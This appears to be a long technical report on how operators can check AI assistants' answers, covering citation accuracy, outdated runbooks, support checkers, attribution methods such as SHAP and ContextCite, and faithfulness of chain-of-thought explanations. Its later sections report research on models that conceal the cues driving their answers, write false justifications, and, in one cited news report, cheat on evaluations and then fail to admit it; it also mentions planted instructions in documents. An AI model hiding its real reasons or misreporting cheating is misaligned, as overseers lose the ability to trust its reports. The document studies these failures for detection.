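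Audits with other methods have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another benchmark it cites, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. Results vary too much between methods to give one current rate of citation accuracy.

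Figures for operations documents are harder to find. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. The assistant searches logbooks, maintenance requests, technical documents and staff chats. On 50 test questions, answers from the fullest version of the system contained 70.3 percent of the essential facts, compared with 63.8 percent for a version with a basic keyword search. This score does not depend on the citations, so an answer could score well while citing the wrong documents.

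### Automatic support checkers

Operators cannot read every cited passage during an outage, so a tool might use a second model to check whether those passages support its claims. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly small model trained for this task. The model takes a document and a claim, and returns a label (supported or unsupported) with a short explanation. A claim counts as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

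To make the training data, the researchers had a larger model write labels and explanations for existing examples, then removed those with wrong labels or unhelpful explanations. They first trained FaithLens on this data, then rewarded it for correct labels and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct label. This reward encourages useful explanations but does not guarantee that they reflect how FaithLens reached its label.

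Si and colleagues measured performance on 12 datasets with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. FaithLens averaged 86.4, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.2 (86.1) and better than MiniCheck, an earlier specialised checker (80.7). FaithLens cost about 10 cents to run on 1,200 examples, against $15.30 for GPT-5.2. On a dataset of answers written from retrieved documents, which is closer to an operator's situation, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher (89.2 against 86.8). The datasets cover tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, so a checker may do worse on runbooks full of commands and abbreviations.

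A checker this accurate still passes some unsupported claims. Suppose documents support 60 of 100 claims, and the checker correctly labels 86 percent of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It would pass about 52 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, so roughly one in ten of the claims it passed would lack support. It would also wrongly flag about 8 supported claims.

A checker of this kind cannot detect that a document is out of date, because it compares the claim only with the document. Given the queue runbook and the claim about seven days, even a perfect checker would return "supported", which would be correct by its definition. To find the error, it would need more information, such as the live queue's current setting or a note that the runbook applies only to the old version.

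### Outdated documents

An outdated document, such as the wiki page in Amazon's incident, can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which accepted knowledge or guidance had changed, 60 of them about software. They asked models each question without a document, then repeated the questions each model got right with an outdated document in the prompt to see whether it still answered correctly.

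Four open-weight models were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. They lost 17 to 35 percent of their correct answers about software and up to 91 percent in medicine. In a smaller medical test without that instruction, two models still lost 30 and 37 percent. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

This problem may be harder for operators. A model may have learned in training that a public programming interface has changed, but its only information about a company's own queue probably comes from the documents. Tools may also give the model an instruction like the one that did harm in this experiment. For example, Purdue's assistant must answer only from the passages it receives. This discourages invented commands but probably gives outdated passages more influence.

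Adding a date to the document does not help much. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues used the same old document and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. The models' answers changed little, even when the document had expired by the later date. When the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

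This suggests that each runbook should carry information about what it applies to:

- **System version.** Software could compare the version in the runbook with the one the live queue reports, and warn the operator if they differ.
- **Last review.** This date would show whether anyone had confirmed the text since the spring upgrade. The date of the last edit is a poor substitute, because the edit may only have fixed a typo.
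- **Owner.** The operator would know whom to ask, and the company could find runbooks whose owner has left.

Ahmed and colleagues also recommend recording when guidance takes effect and what it replaces. These records help only if someone keeps them accurate. In a separate test, ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct. It made little difference when dates were missing, and wrong dates could cause the outdated document to rank higher.

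Sainju and colleagues have software look for new and changed records every day, so the assistant soon finds a corrected procedure. But updating the search index does not help if nobody has corrected the procedure, because the index will still contain the old one.

The Purdue team relied partly on broad rules. It left out 19,714 older tickets because many concerned retired hardware, and it ranks pages about other clusters below the rest. When the documentation and the model trained on tickets disagree about a command or file path, the assistant should follow the documentation. This is a sensible way to decide which source to trust, but it may make some answers less correct. The combined assistant scored 2.66 out of 5 for correctness, against 3.20 for the ticket model alone. The comparison is biased towards the ticket model because the reference answers also came from tickets, but tickets may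 also record fixes that the documentation leaves out.

### Whether the model used the document it cites

Even a correct citation to a current document may not show where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) describes "post-rationalization", in which a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

They tested for it with Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They recorded which documents the model cited, copied a short phrase from its answer into a document it had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. If the model cited the documents it had used, the added phrase should have made no difference. But it cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 percent when the document was relevant but previously uncited.

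Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked what it cited without the added phrase. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

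Citations moved in this way for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 percent on one based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. The test does not establish this, because a citation that moves after someone alters a document may have been faithful before. They acknowledge that a model that must answer from the passages could reasonably cite one that now contains the words. The test does show that matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage.

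Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two did about as well as the original model, and one did slightly worse. The rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited, so they did not favor citing the right one.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal values between the two runs to see which affected the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The values at the point where the model gave its answer mattered less than the researchers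 had expected. They conclude that the model can decide to cite through a process separate from the one that produces the answer. The experiment used short factual questions, but the result is a reason for caution with runbooks, since the old and new versions usually contain the same names.

An operator who finds the claim in a current runbook does not need to know which document the model used. The model's source matters more when a team wants to prevent a mistake from recurring. The team could correct the seven-day figure in the runbook and find that the tool still gives the old one because the model learned it in training. Methods such as ContextCite, which removes parts of the prompt and measures the effect on the answer, can help the team check whether the figure came from the runbook before relying on the correction.

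## Scores that say which inputs shaped the answer

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of the input influenced the answer, which makes them a more direct test than a citation of whether the model used a document. In the queue example, a high score for the runbook would suggest that the model took the seven-day figure from it. But a score depends on what the method changed in the input and what it measured in the output, so an operator can easily read too much into it.

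### LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Researchers developed the best-known scoring methods for models that take a fixed list of inputs, or features, and return a number. For example, a model might take a disk's temperature and number of read errors and return the probability that the disk will fail within a week.

**LIME** makes many altered versions of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

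**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. The score for feature *i* is the average change in the output when that feature joins a set of the others:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature *i*. Here *n* is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the features could be added.

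Suppose the disk model returns 0.1 with neither reading, 0.3 with the temperature alone, 0.4 with the error count alone, and 0.9 with both. The error count raises the output by 0.3 if it is included first and by 0.6 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 0.45. The temperature raises it by 0.2 or 0.5, so its score is 0.35. The two scores add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

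Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to choose what to put in its place. The usual version of SHAP uses values from the training data, regardless of the values of the other features. Another version uses only values that fit the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. If hot disks tend to have more errors, for example, the two versions can give different scores for the same prediction.

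**Integrated Gradients** starts from a baseline, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input, adding up the model's slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input, *b* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Computing the slopes requires access to the model's weights.

### Why a score of zero can hide a strong effect

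People naturally take a zero score to mean that a feature doesn't matter, and a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion follows if the method has two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the scores of all features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline.
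- A method is *linear* if it treats separate effects separately. When the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score must be the same as if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is reasonably smooth. LIME does not.

The one-feature model f(x) = 10x(1 − x) shows the problem. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 0 at both points, so any complete method must give *x* a score of 0. Yet moving *x* from 1 to 0.9 changes the output from 0 to 0.9. Integrated Gradients gives 0 because the slope falls from +10 at the baseline to −10 at the input, and the two halves of the path cancel out. The score would be the same for a model that always returns 0, so a person who saw only the score could not tell the two models apart.

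The theorem extends this to richer models. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near the current input, and decides by some rule that uses only the scores. For any such rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a falling output when the output does fall, and specificity is the probability that it rules out a fall when the output rises. Both are worst cases over all the models the user might be facing. No rule can do better than a coin flip, which gives 50 percent for each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both by changing the function farther from the input.

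The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, with part of the baseline outside the range that the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

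This worst-case result does not show that a particular score for a particular model is wrong, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

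They propose querying the model repeatedly on the exact question. To learn whether the model would assign a higher risk to a slightly hotter disk, an engineer can run it at several slightly higher temperatures. This takes few queries if the question is narrow. In their example, the user wants to detect a 1 percent change in output when inputs vary by 5 percent, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. For a 90 percent chance of detecting the change, their formula gives five random queries with one feature, but roughly 20,000 with ten features that vary together.

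### What is harder with a language model

The theorem as proved does not cover a passage in a prompt, which has only two values, present or absent. A similar problem remains, because removing the runbook shows how much the answer depends on having it, but not what the model would answer if the runbook gave 24 hours.

**Choosing the output to score.** A language model returns text, which the software must turn into a number. In *llmSHAP*, a study of Shapley values for language models, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) measure how close each new answer is in meaning to the original. This works with any model that returns text, but the measure might rate "restart the consumer" and "do not restart the consumer" as nearly the same. The software can instead use the probability that the model would write the original answer again, word for word, but some providers do not offer access to the probabilities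 this requires.

The software can score words, sentences, passages or whole documents. Smaller units locate an influence more precisely, but they depend on one another more, and there are more of them to test.

**Computation.** An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of units. Ten passages have 1,024 sets, and twenty have over a million. Sampling reduces the number of model calls, but it can still be large. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used only four random orderings of 21 features and still needed about 440 model calls to explain each prediction. Each call takes more computation if the model reasons at length before answering.

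**Random sampling.** Shapley scores add up to the total change because each set's output is added once and subtracted once. If the software queries a language model again each time, the two answers may differ and fail to cancel. If the disk model varied in this way, returning 0.3 for the temperature alone on one run and 0.5 on the next, the error count's score could fall from 0.45 to 0.35, and the two scores would add up to 0.7 instead of 0.8.

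Software can avoid this by saving the first answer for each set and reusing it. Naudot and colleagues warn that this may make users think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several answers makes the scores steadier but does not guarantee that they add up.

### How ContextCite scores a prompt

ContextCite needs far fewer runs than an exact Shapley calculation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, designed it to find the parts of a prompt that caused a statement, as distinct from those that support it. It works in five steps:

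1. **Split the context.** The software divides the documents and data in the prompt into units, usually sentences.
2. **Remove random parts.** It makes 32 versions of the context, in which each sentence has a 50 percent chance of staying.
3. **Record the probability of the original response.** For each version, it calculates the probability *p* that the model would have written the same response. It then converts this to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula.
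4. **Fit a sparse linear model.** It looks for a formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises weights other than zero, so most sentences end up with none.
5. **Read the weights.** Each sentence's weight is its score.

The third step doesn't generate a new answer, which avoids the problem of random sampling. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and the method traced the answer mainly to two of them. 32 versions can be enough because the number needed depends mostly on how many sentences matter and grows only slowly with the length of the text. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as the original response, but the runs can happen in parallel.

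Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. It fell at least as far when they removed the sentences ContextCite chose as when they removed those chosen by simpler methods, such as text similarity or the model's attention weights.

When researchers planted malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in over 95 percent of cases. The method could help operators whose agents read tickets or logs that outsiders can write to.

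The method has trouble with sentences that depend on one another. Suppose a runbook reads, "The payments queue keeps messages for seven days. The audit queue keeps them for 24 hours. It needs a manual restart." If the software removes the middle sentence, "it" now refers to the payments queue.

The same difficulty arises when one sentence of the response follows from another. For example, a tool might write that the queue keeps messages for seven days, and then that the operator can safely stop the consumer until Monday. The operator will act on the second sentence, but ContextCite may find no source for it in the documents because the model can infer it from the first. An operator should therefore ask for scores on the factual claim rather than the conclusion. A long chain of thought probably makes this worse, since the final answer can follow from reasoning the model has already written.

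### Two copies of one runbook

Duplicates are common in operations, where teams copy runbooks between wikis and paste them into tickets. Suppose a search retrieves the queue runbook twice, from a wiki and from a code repository. The probability that the model gives the seven-day answer depends on which copies it has.

| Copies in the prompt | Probability of the seven-day answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
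| Wiki only | 0.9 |
| Repository only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing one copy at a time leaves the probability at 0.9, so each copy gets a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. An operator might conclude that the runbook had no influence, even though it raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

The Shapley value also counts the case in which a copy arrives first. Each copy then scores:

½ × (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4

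The two copies score 0.4 each, which adds up to 0.8, the runbook's whole effect. But an operator would be wrong to read 0.4 as the effect of deleting one copy, because deleting only one changes nothing.

ContextCite would give both copies a positive score, but its linear formula cannot describe this case because it has to add the same amount for a copy whether or not the other is there. Without the LASSO penalty, the best fit to the table predicts a probability of 0.25 with neither copy, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, so it predicts a sizeable drop from deleting one copy. With five copies, only one in 32 random versions of the context would omit them all, on average, so the samples might hardly ever show the runbook's effect.

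Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few of the random versions and checking whether the formula predicts them correctly. The problem also affects scanned pages and charts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) points out that when a method covers part of a page to see whether the answer changes, the answer can stay the same if the fact appears elsewhere.

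Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose scoring each part of the prompt by the information it adds beyond all the rest. They prove that exact duplicates get a score of zero, and present this as an advantage because repeating an instruction should not make it look more important. For the runbook, however, the method produces the same misleading zeros as removing one copy at a time. It also conflicts with their own analogy, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first should get most of the credit, because the formula gives identical copies the same score.

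It is better here to remove both copies together, which lowers the probability by 0.8. Software can easily find exact copies but will have more trouble finding an old ticket that gives the same figure in different words.

### When the model already knows the content

Now suppose the model learned the seven-day figure in training and gives it with probability 0.9 with or without the runbook. Every row of the table would then read 0.9, and removal and Shapley would both give each copy a score of zero, which correctly measures the text's effect. But a manual for an office printer would also score zero, so the score cannot help the operator tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

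*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, July 2026) tested four methods on this problem. The researchers gave three open-weight models 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from a collection they later used to train the model further and three from a collection they kept out of that training. They compared each method's scores before and after the training. If a method credited passages for supporting the answer, regardless of what the model already knew, its ranking of the six should have stayed much the same.

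The rankings changed considerably. The table shows how well they matched, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The researchers also used the scores to guess which passages came from the training collection. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the best result for any method and model was 52 percent.

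This second result counts against the methods less than it seems to. None of them was designed to identify where knowledge came from, so the researchers had to add their own rules for turning scores into labels. The labels recorded which collection a passage belonged to, but a model may have known some of the other passages from its original training. The changed rankings may also be appropriate, since a method that measures the effect of the text should lower a passage's score if the model no longer needs it. Still, the test confirms that operators cannot treat a low score as a sign that a passage is irrelevant.

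In the same study, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest were enough on their own for the largest model to recover all the accuracy that the full context had added. But removing those three lost only 44 percent of that gain, because the other passages were partly redundant with them.

A more direct test is to change a fact and ask again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the documents, and replaced it throughout the documents with a false one. A model that repeated the original value must have relied on memory. This happened for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of claims, depending on the model.

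Abbas and colleagues then checked whether existing methods could identify these claims without changing the documents. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method compared the model's probabilities at the exact word in dispute with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. They still consider this too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what information the model had rather than what information it used.

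An operator can copy the substitution test by changing "seven days" to "five days" in a copy of the prompt. The details affect the result:

- **Change every occurrence.** The researchers at first edited the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.
- **Use a believable value.** When they moved dates by two to five years, one model fell back on memory for 4.6 percent of claims. When they moved them by more than a century, the figure was 16.3 percent.
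- **Expect some models to notice.** The largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave the false value but objected to the source in about a quarter of cases. Today's much stronger models may well do so more often.

If the answer changes to five days, the model follows the runbook when it conflicts with the model's memory. The model may still have relied on memory for the original answer, when the two agreed.

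### When methods disagree with each other

Attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP often disagreed on four real datasets. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients to rank the same written explanations of language models' answers. The two methods ranked the same explanation first in only about a fifth of the 10,880 examples.

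Sometimes the methods disagree mainly about order. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The two methods shared eight of their ten highest-scoring features, but their rankings of those features matched so weakly that the agreement could have been chance. An operator with time to check only one or two inputs could end up checking different ones depending on the method.

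Scoring methods can also agree with one another and still be inaccurate. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, a very old model, and then altered those features to measure the effect on its output. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a related method agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. In the main test, however, their scores correlated with the measured size of the effects at no more than 0.28 and did not reliably predict the direction. The study did not score prompt text, but it gives operators a reason not to trust a result just because two similar methods produce it.

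Attribution scores can also conflict with a model's stated reasons. AlMarri and colleagues had four small language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of figures. They also asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the answer with the direction SHAP found. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57 percent, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Guessing would give 33 percent.

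AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models poorly understand how they make predictions. But the models were asked about a feature's impact on the "classification task", which they could reasonably have taken to mean its effect on real bankruptcies. SHAP is also an uncertain standard to judge them by, given the theorem. Because the two accounts disagree, at least one is unreliable, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

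A tool that turns scores into prose can introduce further errors. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main factors behind a credit decision, with a sign showing whether each raised or lowered the risk. In the case they examined, the model described three factors as raising the risk when their signs indicated the opposite. A tool that summarises attribution scores in words should also show the numbers.

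### Questions an operator can still answer

These methods are most useful when the question matches the change that the software makes to the prompt.

| Question | Test | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentences should I read first? | Run ContextCite on the factual claim | Start with the highest scores, but do not rule out sentences with low ones |
| Did a planted instruction steer the answer? | Run ContextCite and read the top few sentences | A high score for text that has no business giving instructions is a warning |
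| Does the advice depend on this old ticket? | Remove the ticket and all its copies, then ask several times | If the advice usually disappears, it depended on the ticket |
| Would the tool follow the runbook if the figure changed? | Change the figure everywhere in the prompt, then ask again | If the answer changes to match, the tool follows the runbook on this point |
| Could the model have answered from memory? | Ask without any documents | If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the documents, but it may have used them |

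With an agent, these tests cover only the last step unless someone repeats the whole investigation. Suppose an old ticket led an agent to query the wrong database. Removing the ticket from the final prompt may not change the answer, because the results of that query are still in the prompt. To measure the ticket's full influence, the team would have to remove it at the start and rerun the investigation, preferably several times because the agent's queries will vary.

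A team that has corrected the runbook after an incident can start by asking the original question several times with the new version in the prompt. If the tool still answers "seven days", the team can remove documents one group at a time to check whether another copy of the old figure is the cause.

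## The model's own explanation of its answer

Asking the model to explain its answer takes one call, while testing which inputs shaped the answer can take dozens. The explanation can also cover things that scores leave out, such as why the agent rejected another possible cause. It will almost certainly be plausible, but researchers have spent several years trying to measure how often such explanations are also faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

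### Three texts that look alike

Suppose an agent blames slipped exchange rates for the wrong revenue figure. The tool might show the operator any of these texts as its explanation:

- **Reasoning written before the answer.** This is the chain of thought. The model reads its own text as it goes on writing, so the text can change the diagnosis.
- **A provider's summary of that reasoning.** A summary can drop the detail that mattered. If the full text reads "the on-call lead suspects the dashboard query, so start there", the summary might say only "checked the dashboard query first".
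- **A justification requested afterwards.** The operator asks why, and the model writes something new. This text cannot have influenced a diagnosis that already existed, and the model may no longer have its earlier reasoning in front of it.

Much of the research concerns the chain of thought, which operators often cannot read. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the main providers returned in May 2026. OpenAI gave its customers a summary of the reasoning and a count of its length, but not the text. Anthropic could return the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, and for some models it returned nothing by default. Operators can always ask a model to justify its answer, but Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports government tests in which models that had cheated admitted it less than half the time when asked.

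### The hint test

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with the stated ones. The *hint test* gets around this by adding a reason that the researchers chose themselves. Applied to the revenue case, it would work like this:

1. **Ask the question.** The model reads the payment records and blames the exchange-rate table.
2. **Plant a cue that points elsewhere.** The researchers ask again, but now the prompt also says that the on-call lead suspects the dashboard query.
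3. **Keep the cases where the answer changes to match.** If the model now blames the dashboard query, the cue probably caused the change. If it still blames the table, or blames something else, the researchers set the case aside.
4. **Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.**

The score is a simple fraction:

rate = cases where the text admits the cue / cases where the answer changed to match it

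If the cue changes the answer to 40 questions out of 100, and the text mentions this in 28 of those, the rate is 70 percent. The rate excludes the other 60 questions.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a cue to the prompt that could bias the model's answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the cue. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A", and the models began to choose "A" too. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

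Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that did, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reported that the researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues. The models often wrote false arguments for these answers and did not mention relying on the cues.

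### Twelve open-weight models

Both models in Anthropic's study are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models from nine developers, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 usable cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

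The type of cue made a large difference.

| What the prompt claimed | Cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

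The two lowest rates are the most worrying for operators, because incident tickets often contain colleagues' opinions and earlier diagnoses. However, Young did not test tickets, and a model may behave differently when analyzing telemetry than when answering exam questions.

The figures depend heavily on the method used to identify acknowledgements. The 69.7 percent comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. Young's second method, which searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6 percent overall. For the professor cue, the first method gave 53.9 percent and the second gave 97.3 percent on the same texts. A likely reason is that most of the texts mentioned the professor, but many then argued for the answer on other grounds.

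The published figures contradict Young's claim that the models' relative rankings hold under both methods. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with the first method and top with the second. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost double Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a looser definition and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A team should therefore not choose a model based on one such score.

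Young also searched for the telltale words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompts asked the model to select exactly one option, so a short answer would not naturally mention the cue. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer will usually miss any mention of the cue in the reasoning.

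### What silence about a hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the conclusion researchers have drawn from such results. A model's computation involves a huge number of values acting together, and any explanation in sentences must leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the cue may therefore be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 percent of the texts failed the hint test, and then examined the failures in other ways.

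One check replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the text. Another check trains the model further so that it forgets a single reasoning step, then tests whether the answer changes. Many chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed one of these checks, and for some models more than half did.

A third check measures how much of a cue's effect passes through the reasoning. The researchers can give the model reasoning written under different conditions and record the probability of each answer. Here are invented figures for the revenue case.

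| Is the cue in the prompt? | Reasoning supplied to the model | Probability of blaming the dashboard query |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the cue | 0.1 |
| Yes | Written without the cue | 0.3 |
| No | Written with the cue | 0.5 |

Direct effect of the cue = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Effect through the reasoning = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

In this example, the lead's remark influences the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even if the reasoning never mentions the lead. Zaman and Srivastava found that when the cue was a professor's opinion, it had an effect through the reasoning in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore did more than justify an answer the model had already settled on. But in a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning shifted the answer away from the cue when the cue was a tag containing the answer.

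This is a strong reply to the claim that written reasoning is mere decoration, but it is less reassuring for an operator. When the reasoning moves toward the lead's theory without mentioning the lead, the operator can check the steps but can't see why the agent went that way. An operator who knew the reason might discount the theory, particularly if the lead had not looked at the data.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more chances. They drew 128 responses to each question, kept those that followed the cue, and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention it:

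faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of responses that followed the cue, *c* is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor cue and 16 responses, the probability was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. The probability hardly rose when the cues were hidden in tags or in marks beside the answer, which by the paper's reasoning points to real unfaithfulness.

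They treat the steady rise as evidence that the model's reports are incomplete rather than occasionally faithful by luck. But the formula rises with *k* in either case. A model that mentions the cue in one response out of ten will mention it at least once in 16 responses about 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). An operator normally reads one response, so the relevant rate is for a single response.

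The study's measurements are also weak, because the model that judged whether a text mentioned the cue was often wrong and found only 31 percent of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two checks using only texts that contained none of the cue's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps a reader predict the model's other answers. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be able to predict what it will say about a similar but younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The test needs no planted cue, so it still works on models that have become hard to mislead.

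They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in at most two details. A model answered the first case and explained itself. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

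normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 percent. A gain of 100 percent would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they made predictions worse.

The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The best model's explanations corrected about a third of the mistakes. Results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of an explanation written for the user.

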